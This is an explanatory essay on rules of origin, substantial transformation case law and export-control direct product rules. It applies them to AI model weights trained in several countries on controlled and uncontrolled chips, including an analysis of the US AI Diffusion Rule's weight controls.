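# Rules of origin and substantial transformation tests applied to AI models

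## What rules of origin decide, and how an AI model is made

A rule of origin is a legal test that assigns a product to a country. The result affects what duty an importer pays, whether an embargo or quota applies, whether a government agency may buy the product and what must appear on its label. Origin is obvious for a sack of potatoes but harder to determine for a laptop with a Taiwanese processor, Korean memory and a Chinese case, because several countries could plausibly count as its origin.

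Some governments restrict who may buy the most capable AI chips. A company that trains a model on those chips gets a file of numbers, which it can copy to another country over an ordinary network connection. Whether a restriction on the chips should also apply to that file depends on when the model counts as a product of the chips. Trade law has long dealt with similar questions, mostly about physical goods. Below, "controlled chips" are AI chips whose sale or use is restricted by law or agreement, and "uncontrolled chips" are all other AI chips.

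### What origin is for

In *Substantial Transformation*, the trade lawyer John Peterson calls a product's country of origin its "passport". The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body that supports national customs services, uses the term economic nationality in its handbook *Rules of Origin*, as distinct from geographical nationality. Customs officers determine origin last, after classifying the goods under a tariff code and establishing their value, because many origin rules depend on both.

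Most trade measures that single out a country need a rule of origin. Hoekman and Inama (2018) point out in *Harmonization of Rules of Origin* that if the European Union puts an anti-dumping duty on a Chinese product, customs must work out which imports are Chinese. If India opened its public contracts to Chinese suppliers, it would have to decide what a Chinese product is. American law requires imported goods to carry the English name of their country of origin, so that the final buyer can see it. Trade statistics and sanctions also rely on origin.

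Lawyers divide the rules into two kinds. Preferential rules decide whether a product qualifies for the lower duty that a trade agreement or a scheme for poorer countries offers. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, requires 75% regional value content for cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Hoekman and Inama compare a preferential rule to a conditional tax, in that an importer whose goods fail it pays the ordinary tariff. The WCO handbook cites studies that put the cost of origin certificates at about 5% of the value of the goods, and reports that some traders would rather pay the duty than collect the paperwork.

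Non-preferential rules cover everything else, including anti-dumping duties, quotas, labels and public procurement. A trader who wants a tariff preference has good reason to prove a product's origin, but a trader facing an anti-dumping duty or an embargo would often prefer that the product came from somewhere else. Developers would have the same preference under a rule that restricted AI models because of the chips used to develop them.

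The United States has no general statute for non-preferential origin, though textiles and clothing have their own law. For most other goods, the Congressional Research Service explains, the customs service decides case by case. It usually assigns origin to the country where the product last underwent a substantial transformation, meaning processing that turns inputs into a new article with a different name, character or use.

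### Wholly obtained goods, and everything else

The World Trade Organization's 1994 *Agreement on Rules of Origin* contains a formula for the common rules it was meant to produce. Under this formula, a good originates in the country where it was wholly obtained or, if several countries were involved in producing it, in the country where the last substantial transformation took place.

The WCO handbook's list of "wholly obtained" goods covers minerals from a country's ground, plants harvested there, animals born and raised there, goods made only from these, and scrap and waste. Chilean copper ore qualifies, but hardly any manufactured product with an international supply chain does.

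For the rest, governments use three tests to give substantial transformation a definite meaning:

- **Change of tariff heading.** A good originates where processing moved it into a different heading of the Harmonized System, the product nomenclature that customs services share, from the headings of its foreign inputs.
- **Value content.** A good originates in a country, or in a group of countries, that contributed at least a set share of its value.
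- **Listed processes.** A good originates where a named operation took place, such as a particular chemical reaction or the sewing of a garment's main seams.

Oil shows how the heading test works. Crude falls under heading 2709 and diesel under 2710, so refining crude into diesel changes the heading.

### Why there is no worldwide rule

The 1994 agreement gave governments three years to write one set of non-preferential rules for all goods. Work began in July 1995. The technical committee held 18 formal sessions, according to the WCO's *Harmonization Work Programme*, and in 1999 it sent 486 unresolved issues to the WTO's Committee on Rules of Origin for a political decision. By July 2002 that committee had approved 348 of them but had not resolved the other 138.

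The unresolved questions included whether roasting coffee gives it a new origin or whether it keeps the origin of the green beans. Negotiators also could not agree on milk powder, oil refining and machine assembly. The answers mattered even where the questions sound trivial, because a country that grows beans and a country that roasts them have different interests, and the same answer would have applied to duties, quotas and labels.

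Peterson attributes the failure of the talks to disagreement over method. Some countries decided origin by commercial identity, others by tariff heading, value or listed process, and most wanted their own system adopted worldwide. Hoekman and Inama stress what negotiators called the "implications issue". A single rule for all purposes would have limited the discretion of the agencies that run anti-dumping and similar policies, and the United States in particular objected. The record fits Hoekman and Inama's account better. Members had already settled 72% of the product disputes, the agreement had made change of tariff heading the starting point, and the WCO handbook describes the implications issue as a major barrier to finishing. Members did still disagree over method, since rules based on added value were also among the twelve hardest topics.

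Formal negotiations stopped in the mid-2000s. In 2022 the committee's chair, Gauer (2022), still referred to a "stalemate" in *Report on the Current Functioning of the Committee on Rules of Origin*. In May 2026 the WTO Secretariat counted 58 members that apply non-preferential rules, 61 that do not and 21 that had yet to say, in a news note titled *Members advance transparency work in rules of origin, explore trade facilitation links* (2026). The same product can therefore have one origin in Japan and another in the European Union. It can also have two origins within one country, if the anti-dumping authority applies a stricter test than other agencies do. Trade law thus has several definitions of origin that could be borrowed for AI models.

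### Origin and taint

An origin rule assigns a product to one country. The WCO's *Non-preferential rules of origin* states that harmonized rules should assign "only one origin to each good", however many countries took part in making it. A taint rule determines whether a restricted input went into the product, or whether more of it did than is permitted. The two rules can give answers that seem contradictory but are both correct.

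Suppose a refinery in India buys Russian crude and ships diesel to Rotterdam. Under a change-of-heading test the diesel is Indian, but the EU still bars it. In its guidance, *Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil* (2026), the EU expects importers to show that no Russian crude went into the fuel. If Russian and other crude mix in a tank that feeds the refinery, nobody can certify the resulting fuel, and the EU bars it. The EU also rejects mass balancing, in which a refinery assigns its Russian barrels to domestic customers on paper and its other barrels to Europe. It does accept a physically separate production line, with evidence. The guidance allows Russian oil only as unpumpable residue at the bottom of a tank.

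A similar British ban took effect on 20 May 2026. Under the UK government's *Guidance on third country processed oil product measures* (2026), fuel made from Russian crude remains barred even after a trader blends it with other fuel in another country. Kazakh crude that picks up small volumes of Russian oil in a shared pipeline is exempt. A general licence also allows imports of diesel and jet fuel for now, which greatly weakens the ban.

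A restriction can take transformation into account, however. The US ban on Russian aluminum, copper and nickel did not cover metal that had become part of a different product abroad, as the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2024), confirmed in April 2024. The US ban on Russian diamonds, by contrast, covered stones cut and polished in other countries if they weighed 1.0 carat or more, a limit that fell to 0.5 carats in September 2024 (OFAC 2024). The ban applied to these stones even though customs might well record another country as their origin, as a legal commentary on Mondaq noted. Because the limit was based on weight rather than Russian content, smaller stones cut and polished abroad fell outside this rule even though all their material came from a Russian mine.

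Origin can still serve as evidence of taint. Under the *Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil* guidance, officials presume that fuel originating in a country with net exports of crude was made from local oil, so the importer has to prove only the fuel's origin. This saves customs and traders some work, but officials can demand evidence about the crude itself if they have good grounds to suspect that disproportionate amounts of Russian oil are arriving in that country.

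An AI model is tainted if a rule restricts it as a product of controlled chips. Such a rule would depend on the hardware used, wherever it is located. A model could therefore be tainted even if it originates in a friendly country, and a model from a country under embargo could have been made without ever running on a controlled chip.

The comparison with oil is imperfect because some of the crude ends up in the diesel, but no part of a chip ends up in a model. In that respect the chip is more like the refinery than the crude. Export-control law has a separate instrument, the direct product rule, for goods made with restricted technology or equipment.

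### How a model is made

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A comparatively short program uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the search for good weights, and it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers measure that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model's weights, although people disagree about which operations to count.

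A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so converting FLOP into chip-hours requires knowing the chip's speed. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 694,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on a thousand chips. A chip twice as fast needs half the chip-hours for the same FLOP, so a comparison between old and new chips can give different results in FLOP and in chip-hours.

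**Pretraining** usually comes first. The developer starts with random weights and a vast collection of text. The program predicts the next word or word fragment, compares its prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can write fluently and has absorbed much knowledge, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

Developers call most of what follows post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributors, describes improvements in capability as increasingly focused on this phase, according to heise online's news report *AI Safety Report 2026*.

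**Synthetic data** are training material written by a model, such as practice problems with worked solutions. A developer produces them by running a model many times and discarding the poor results. This creates a dataset without changing any model's weights, and the dataset may then be used in any later stage of training.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematical or programming problems, and a person or a program scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing can go into generating the attempts, before any weights change.

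**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, for instance to give the model a certain style or prepare it for legal work. It often needs only a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining, but it can noticeably change the model's behaviour. If one company fine-tunes a model that another company trained, the original is called the base model and the new one a derived model.

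**Quantization** stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes. At 4 bits it fills 50 gigabytes and will run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy. The conversion takes very little compute even though it alters nearly every number in the file.

Developers also use compute for work that never enters the finished model directly. They try out settings on small models, test ideas that lead nowhere and abandon runs that go wrong. The lessons from this work may strongly affect the final weights.

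### A hypothetical model

Developers can send weights and datasets over networks, so they can carry out each stage in a different country and on different chips. The table describes an invented model made this way, with amounts and locations chosen to make the legal tests easy to compare on the same facts.

| Stage | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Country | Chips |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 | A | Uncontrolled |
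| Synthetic data generation | 1.0 | B | Controlled |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | C | Controlled |
| Final fine-tuning | 0.01 | D | Uncontrolled |
| Experiments and failed runs | 4.0 | B | Controlled |

The table has no total because adding up all five rows would mean counting experiments and failed runs as training compute, which is open to dispute.

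## The substantial transformation test and how it treats software

The words "name, character or use" come from a dispute about beer corks. The brewer Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain, cleaned and coated them, and used them in bottles of beer for export. American law refunded the duty on imported materials used to manufacture goods for export, so the brewer claimed $27,000. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Anheuser-Busch Assn. v. United States* (1908). "Manufacture implies a change, but every change is not manufacture," Justice Joseph McKenna wrote for the Court, in a passage that Peterson quotes. Manufacture had to produce a new and different article with a distinctive name, character or use. The treatment adapted the corks to a special use, but McKenna did not consider that manufacturing.

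In 1940 an appeals court applied the same formula to country-of-origin labels. An American company had bought wooden blocks marked "Japan", drilled holes in them and inserted bristles. The court held that the resulting hairbrushes and toothbrushes did not have to be labeled as Japanese. Courts have since used the formula in cases about quotas, tariff preferences and government purchases, as Peterson recounts.

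### How courts apply the test

According to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Slip Op. 22-17*, a 2022 decision about power supplies sold by Cyber Power, a change in name, character or use is enough, though a change in name carries the least weight. In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Mark Barnett (2016) reviewed how courts had assessed character and use. For character, they usually look for a substantial alteration of the article itself. In a case about hand tools, heat treatment had changed the microstructure of the metal but not its form or chemical composition, and the court found no change in character. For use, they compare what the article was good for before and after processing. In a case about Japanese steel sheet, the galvanized sheet was interchangeable with the original in perhaps less than 1 or 2% of cases, and the court accepted that as a change in use.

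The test's outcomes are hard to predict. Peterson points out that putting filler sheets into a binder to make a photo album counted as a substantial transformation, while drawing rigid steel rod into flexible wire did not.

Congress has occasionally written the test out in more detail. In August 2026, Judge M. Miller Baker confirmed in *JBF Bahrain W.L.L. v. United States* that one such definition governs imports under the trade agreement with Bahrain. A material must lose its separate identity in processing and also meet at least one of three conditions: it goes from multiple uses to limited uses, its physical properties change significantly, or the operation is complex. Simple combining, packaging and dilution with water do not count. The definition applies only to that agreement, but it is more specific than anything in the general case law.

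*Data General v. United States* (1982) is one of two court decisions especially relevant to AI models. American engineers had programmed imported memory chips (PROMs) that could not store or return any information when they arrived. Programming opened or closed tiny fuses inside each chip, a change that was invisible to the naked eye but detectable by electronic tests. The government called this a finishing step. As U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013) recounts, the court held that programming had given the chip its function and so its character. Copying the pattern from a master chip was quick, but designing the pattern and producing the master had taken much time and expertise. Both the design work and the copying were done in the United States, so the court did not have to decide which mattered more.

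The second decision, *Energizer Battery*, concerned a military flashlight that Energizer assembled in Vermont from about fifty parts, nearly all of them Chinese. Assembling, testing and boxing one took about seven minutes. Energizer wanted to sell the flashlight to the federal government. Under the Trade Agreements Act, the government generally limits purchases above a certain value to products of the United States and designated countries, and China is not a designated country.

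Barnett found that the flashlight was Chinese. Assembly changed neither the shape nor the material of any part, and a lens ring was still called a lens ring inside the flashlight. Energizer argued that none of the parts could work as a flashlight on its own. Barnett looked instead at whether the parts already had a fixed end use when they arrived, and found that they did. Even the wires came cut to length. American production costs made up 45% of the $23.55 total, but he gave them little weight. He also remarked that someone could take the flashlight apart again, unlike a pillowcase, which can't be turned back into a bolt of cloth. Energizer wrote the flashlight's software in the United States but sent it to China to be loaded onto the circuits, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's original ruling.

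The same court later criticised this reasoning in the Cyber Power litigation. Manufacturers nearly always design parts for a particular product, so if a fixed use ruled out transformation, assembly could never confer origin. The court observed that a finished flashlight does have a different name, character and use from a pile of fifty parts. Peterson agrees and considers the part-by-part comparison a mistake. Barnett himself had accepted that a fixed use does not settle the matter on its own. A fixed use is best read as strong evidence against transformation when the remaining work is simple.

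Customs officials still rely on the substantial transformation test. *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025) concerns a satellite navigation receiver with American circuit boards and final assembly in Thailand. U.S. Customs and Border Protection found that the boards kept their American origin after assembly, partly because they already had a fixed use in the receiver when they left the United States.

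### Compiling source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read but a computer cannot execute until a program called a compiler turns it into object code. A software build consists of compiling the code, joining its modules, correcting errors and packaging the result for installation.

Software companies, like Energizer, have asked customs about origin because they want to sell to the federal government. Before 2012 the rulings concerned software that came with equipment or on a disc. The Government Contractor's *Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software* (2014) describes the first ruling on software sold only as a download, which concerned a database product from a company called Talend. Talend designed the product in France, wrote the source code in China, built the software in France and tested it in China. The build was about 20% of the work. Customs chose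 France as the country of origin because the primary design and the build took place there.

Customs cited *Data General* but, as The Government Contractor noted, never explained how a case about memory chips was relevant to software with no physical form, or why the build was decisive. The objection is a good one because in *Data General* fuses opened or closed inside the chip, while compiling a program causes no comparable change in a physical article.

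The next ruling, H243606 of December 2013, concerned DocAve, AvePoint's set of applications for managing Microsoft SharePoint. AvePoint broke down its development hours by step and country, and did the same in 2025 for another product, FLY Server.

| Step | United States (% of hours) | China (% of hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research | 18 | 2 |
| User interface | 10 | 0 |
| Specifications and architecture | 10 | 0 |
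| Writing source code | 5 | 20 |
| Software build | 15 | 0 |
| Testing | 5 | 10 |
| Preparing for release | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **68** | **32** |

U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that AvePoint's DocAve software was a product of the United States because the build had turned modules from both countries into a new article. The agency also noted that 68% of the hours were worked in the United States. AvePoint supplied no documents to support its percentages, and the agency presumed they were correct.

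Later rulings gave more weight to compiling the software and less to other factors. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Data Protection Software; Substantial Transformation* (2016), the company e-Lock had written its source code in Malaysia, then compiled and tested it in the United States. The agency found that the name had changed from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program.

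Unifyia, which sells identity-management software, wrote 80% of its source code in India. Its American staff designed the product, wrote the remaining code and cleaned up all of it before the build. A platform or server in the United States then converted the source code automatically. In ruling H342822, published as *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection found that this conversion was the last substantial transformation. In the FLY Server case, H349776, the agency found the build sufficient and did not use AvePoint's table of hours in its reasoning, though it repeated the table among the facts (*Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server*, 2025).

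Under these rulings, origin can depend on the location of the server that runs the compiler. They treat an automatic conversion as decisive, whereas seven minutes of manual work in Vermont counted for little in *Energizer*. Customs can defend the difference by arguing that a compiler rewrites the whole program in another form and makes it executable, while Energizer's workers left every part as it was. But this defence works only if labour and cost hardly matter, and the *Data General* court did consider time and expertise.

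The customs agency was also more cautious about the effect of its 2025 rulings than about that of its 2013 ruling. In 2025 it found that the last transformation took place in the United States, but referred the companies to the purchasing agency on whether the software was a "U.S.-made end product". Peterson notes that customs rulings on procurement origin have not bound purchasing agencies since a 2020 appeals court decision.

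### Installing finished software

Loading a finished program onto a machine usually does not change the machine's origin. *Domestic Preferences* (2015), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a laptop assembled in a non-designated country. Its maker then loaded the start-up program and operating system in a designated country. Customs considered this downloading rather than programming and did not change the laptop's country of origin, even though the laptop could not function as a computer without the software.

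Customs took a similar view of a tablet from Taiwan that received American firmware, because the tablet already had everything it needed to accept the firmware when it arrived, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Origin of Tablet Computers Is Subject of CBP Ruling*. In a case about a visitor registration system, the scanners and printers already worked as scanners and printers. The added software gave them a specific use but did not change their basic function, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software Application Insufficient to Substantially Transform Existing Hardware Components* (2017).

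A ruling on network transceivers is more favourable to software. Customs found that loading the owner's software transformed the devices that arrived blank. Crowell & Moring's *Preload of Generic Software Precludes Finding of Substantial Transformation in U.S* (2016) explains that other devices arrived with generic software, and that replacing it with a proprietary version did not transform them, even though the new version enhanced and broadened what they could do. The ruling fits *Data General* well but is harder to reconcile with the laptop ruling, since the laptop, like the blank transceivers, did not work before its software was loaded.

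Programming can also count toward substantial transformation as part of a larger operation. Philips assembled an ultrasound system in the United States from subassemblies, some of them from Mexico, and loaded it with software compiled in the United States. In its July ruling, *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered the origin and cost of the parts, along with 60 minutes of American assembly, 100 minutes of programming and 210 minutes of testing. It found that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States because the system could produce diagnostic images only after these steps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Ultrasound System* (2026) reports the same reasoning.

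U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does not appear to have ruled on the origin of a trained AI model. The nearest published ruling of 2026 concerns a server rack with 18 Taiwanese compute trays, each holding two ordinary processors and four graphics processors. Workers in Mexico put the trays into the rack and added cooling, power and networking. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), CBP decided that the rack was still Taiwanese for trade-remedy duties because the trays did the essential processing.

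Copying finished weights to a server in another country would not give the model a new origin, by analogy with the download rulings, but further training might.

### Which stage of training is the build?

To find the origin of the hypothetical model, an official would have to identify the last stage that produced a new article. The table shows the result for each candidate stage. The percentages are shares of a total of 10.01 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes experiments and failed runs.

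| Last transforming stage | Origin | Share of compute | Chips used |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pretraining | A | 69.9% | Uncontrolled |
| Reinforcement learning | C | 20.0% | Controlled |
| Final fine-tuning | D | 0.1% | Uncontrolled |
| Quantization | Wherever it takes place | Negligible | Either kind |

The table has no row for synthetic data generation in country B because the dataset is a separate article and an input to later training, as cloth is an input to a pillowcase.

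The software rulings are hard to apply to these stages. Customs has relied on the difference between text that people read and code that machines run, but weights are never text. A program can run them from the start of training, when they are random and the output is gibberish. No stage first makes the weights usable by a computer, so an argument about origin has to rest on what the model can do and what people use it for.

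Pretraining is the strongest candidate for a transformation. It turns random weights and a collection of text, neither of which can answer a question, into a model that can write fluently. This is close to *Data General*, where a chip without a function acquired one. The process is long and complex, and nobody can reverse it to recover the original text. A critic would reply that a build produces finished software, whereas a freshly pretrained model is not a finished assistant. Pretraining also comes first, so it determines origin only if no later step counts as a transformation.

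Reinforcement learning can turn a program that continues a text into one that solves problems on request. Developers often sell the two under different names, and few customers who want an assistant would accept the base model instead. The galvanized steel case suggests measuring how often buyers treat the two as interchangeable. If they hardly ever do, C has a good claim.

The case against C rests on comparisons with the hand tools and the transceivers. Reinforcement learning changes the values of the weights but normally not their number or arrangement, much as heat treatment changed the tools' microstructure but not their form. The base model also worked before this training, as the transceivers did with generic software. Both comparisons probably understate the change, because the values of a model's weights determine nearly everything it does. But a court that followed the earlier cases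 closely could accept the comparisons.

A last-transformation rule gives its oddest answer for final fine-tuning. Suppose the developer in country D trains the model on a small set of legal documents and sells it as a legal assistant. The product has a new name and a narrower use, and under the Bahrain definition, going from multiple uses to limited uses can count towards a transformation. The small amount of work would not be a serious obstacle under the software rulings, because customs credited Unifyia's automatic conversion without weighing it against the effort of writing the code. Country D could therefore become the origin of the whole model after contributing 0.01 of the 10.01 units of compute, about one part in a thousand.

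*Energizer* is the strongest precedent against that claim. If the developer planned the legal assistant from the start, the model already had a fixed end use when it left C, and the work in D only completed the plan. The visitor-system ruling leads to the same result, because software that selects a specific use for a working device does not transform it. So does the original case, in which Anheuser-Busch had adapted corks to a special use without making a new article. Under these precedents, the claim for D fails and the official would move back to C.

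The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of possible uses, than for a flashlight lens, which fits only one flashlight. If an unrelated company in D downloads the model and makes a legal assistant that the original developer never had in mind, that use was not fixed beforehand. The same training on the same weights could then produce a different origin, depending on who did it and what the first developer intended. Officials would need evidence of companies' plans, which companies can write to suit the rule.

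Relying on fixed use can also assign origin to too early a stage. If the developer intended to build a reasoning assistant all along, an official could treat reinforcement learning, too, as the completion of a plan, and the origin would remain country A. The court identified this problem in the Cyber Power litigation. Developers usually have a product in mind when they begin pretraining, so under a strict reading no later stage could change the origin.

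**Quantization** looks the most like compiling. A program automatically converts the file into a version that runs on smaller machines, and since automation was no obstacle for Unifyia, it should not be one here. But the model could already run before the conversion, and afterwards it does the same things, usually slightly less well. The Bahrain definition excludes packaging and dilution that does not materially alter a good, and a smaller copy of a model resembles both. If quantization counted as substantial transformation, anyone with a suitable computer could also change a model's country of origin in an afternoon, which would make the origin worthless as information.

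Of the four steps, quantization is the least likely to count as a substantial transformation, and a light fine-tune should fail the test unless it creates a product with a clearly different use. That leaves A or C, depending on how much the reinforcement-learned model differs from its base. C seems the better answer if buyers value the model mainly for what it learned during reinforcement learning, but American case law would support either.

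To use this test for taint, a government would have to look at which chips ran the last transforming stage, rather than which country it took place in, and treat the model as tainted if those chips were controlled. The hypothetical model would be tainted if that stage is reinforcement learning. It would be untainted if the stage is pretraining or the final fine-tune, despite the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning done on controlled chips. This approach also departs from ordinary origin law, which disregards the equipment a producer used.

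### Whether a downloaded model is a good

For federal procurement, US customs has treated download-only software as an article with a country of origin since the Talend ruling, but a federal appeals court decided otherwise for import bans in patent cases in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015). ClearCorrect's affiliate in Pakistan prepared digital models of patients' teeth and sent them to Texas, where the company 3D-printed physical models from the files and used those to make plastic aligners. The International Trade Commission, which can block "articles" that infringe American patents, tried to block the data. The court held by two votes to one that articles are material things and that the commission had no power over electronic transmissions. On that reasoning, the commission could not block an AI model that arrived over a network.

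Model weights also lack a tariff heading of their own. Customs can classify a drive with a model on it as a drive, under Harmonized System heading 8523, which covers discs, memory devices and other recorded media. A download has no physical medium to classify, and the American tariff schedule excludes telecommunications transmissions from the goods it covers. A change-of-heading test therefore can't be applied, because neither the base model nor the derived model has a heading.

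WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they have extended this moratorium several times. The March 2024 extension ran until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Without another extension, governments may put duties on downloads, but they would still have to decide how to classify a file, what it is worth and where it comes from. The moratorium covers only duties, so it has never prevented a government from restricting a model because of the chips used to train it.

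## Direct product rules: counting the equipment a thing was made with

Rules of origin normally ignore the equipment used to make a product. To decide where a shirt comes from, a customs officer looks at the cloth and the sewing, but not the sewing machine. The European Union's trade agreements call such equipment a "neutral element", a category that typically includes energy and fuel, plant and equipment, machines and tools, and other goods that do not enter the final product and are not intended to. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a similar category, "indirect materials", which includes fuel, tools, moulds, catalysts and solvents. It treats these materials as originating wherever they came from, so they cannot disqualify a product from a lower duty.

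Excluding production equipment makes sense for ordinary trade. Few factories use only domestic machines, and an official who counted them would have to trace each machine to its maker, then decide whether to count the machines used to make it. A tariff preference is also meant to reward work done in the partner country, regardless of who built the tools.

For an AI model, however, the neutral elements would include the chips, servers, electricity and cooling. The officer would consider only the dataset, the code and, for a derived model, the base model. A rule that controls models because of the chips used to make them therefore has to count equipment that origin law deliberately leaves out.

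### Made with, or containing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, distinguished products that contain a restricted chemical from products made with it. Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined. It dealt first with the chemicals themselves, then with products containing them, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, and finally with products "produced with, but not containing" them. Circuit boards were an important example of the last group, because electronics factories washed them in the solvent CFC-113, practically all of which evaporated before the boards left the building.

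In 1991, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a list of products containing ozone-depleting chemicals. For products made with the chemicals but not containing them, Article 4 required the parties only to determine whether a ban was feasible, and in 1993 they decided it was not. Such a ban would have been hard to enforce because thousands of factories made circuit boards, and a board washed in the solvent CFC-113 looks like one washed in water. An inspector can, by contrast, find refrigerant in a refrigerator's pipes. A ban would also have achieved little by then, since most large manufacturing countries had joined the protocol and were giving up the solvent anyway.

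The United States had meanwhile chosen a milder measure. From 1990 it taxed imported products made with ozone-depleting chemicals as well as products containing them. An importer who could not establish how much of a chemical the factory had used could instead pay 1% of the goods' value. An estimate was good enough because a mistake cost the importer only a little money, while under an import ban the whole shipment could be lost.

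Models are harder to inspect than circuit boards, because a laboratory can look for traces of solvent on a board, while no part of a chip enters a model's weights. However, few companies can train the largest models, and those companies need thousands of expensive chips whose sellers keep records. The 1993 decision is a strong argument against trying at the border to identify models trained on restricted chips, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to account for their equipment.

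### How a direct product rule works

Export-control law has for decades taken into account the equipment used to make a product. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and technology that may also have military uses, define a "direct product" as the immediate product of using a technology or software. A direct product rule applies American law to a foreign-made item because it was made with American technology, or with equipment based on that technology, even if it contains no American parts. This kind of rule became widely known in 2020, when the United States used it to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

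A direct product rule usually has two conditions. The **product scope** specifies what the item is and how its maker produced it. The **destination scope** specifies where it is going or who will use it. An item that meets both is "subject to the EAR", which gives the American government jurisdiction over it. Other provisions then determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

Section 734.9(h) is the rule for advanced chips. In the January 2025 version, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a listed chip falls within the product scope if it is the direct product of certain technology or software, or if it comes from a "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" that is itself a direct product of certain American technology or software.

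Suppose a factory in Taiwan etches chips with a machine built in Japan from listed American technology. The machine is a direct product of that technology, and if it is also a major component of the factory, the chips are subject to the EAR. Customs officials would still call the chips Taiwanese, as they did with the compute trays in the server rack from Mexico. The January 2025 version also covered any destination worldwide, so jurisdiction no longer depended on where the chips were going.

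The EAR define a major component as equipment that is essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. The definition sets no minimum share of the factory's machines, their cost or their output, so one essential machine among several hundred is enough, even if all the others are local.

### The rule written for AI models

The United States extended this method from chips to models a week before President Biden left office, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR. The framework added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items as entry 4E091. It also created a direct product rule, section 734.9(l), for such weights made abroad.

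The bureau chose to control weights because it considered the other parts of a model easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and a competitor may reverse-engineer it, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. The bureau used training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too, so controlling them would have been pointless.

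To decide whether section 734.9(l) covered a model, an official would have had to establish four things:

1. The weights belonged under entry 4E091. They came from a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the developer had not published them, and no exclusion applied.
2. The plant that produced them was outside the United States. Weights produced inside the country were subject to the EAR already.
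3. The plant, or a major component of it, consisted of listed chips, servers or other electronic equipment that were themselves subject to the EAR.
4. The weights were going somewhere. Any destination in the world met this condition.

The third condition made the model rule depend on the chip rule. American technology was used to make a machine, the machine produced a chip, and the chip produced the weights. The product of each step could be foreign and contain nothing American, yet still fall under American jurisdiction. A model trained only on equally fast chips made without any American technology, software or equipment would have been outside section 734.9(l). Because the rule tested for American involvement as well as computing power, an international agreement that restricted all fast chips could not simply copy it.

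The bureau justified the rule by arguing that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips produced with American technology. It therefore thought equipment mattered more here than in ordinary trade. A shirt factory can replace one sewing machine with another, but a developer without advanced chips may be unable to make the model at all. The argument is good for models trained entirely on such chips, but much less convincing for a model whose developer used them for a small part of the work and could have managed without them.

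If a French company had trained a large closed model in France, with French staff and data, on American-designed chips made in Taiwan, the weights would have been subject to the EAR. The company could still have sent them to its own data center in Kenya under a licence exception for companies based in the United States and 18 listed countries and territories, if the site met the bureau's security standards. Selling the weights to a Kenyan bank would have required a licence, and the bureau would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. But the bank could have used the model over the internet, because the framework put no new restrictions on access through an interface.

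### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry applied to "parameters", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as any values learned during training. Developers had to count the operations used in fine-tuning and other later training, but not those used in collecting and curating training data. It is unclear whether they had to count the operations used to generate and filter synthetic data. This work prepares a dataset, but unlike collecting web pages, it takes a great deal of computing on the same chips.

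The entry did not cover published weights or models derived from them with limited further training. The bureau gave several reasons for excluding open models, including their value to small companies and safety researchers. It also noted that no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. A developer could thus have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, but not by selling them to one foreign customer.

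Another exclusion made the threshold change with the capability of the best published model. Entry 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one that matched the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the bureau for a ruling.

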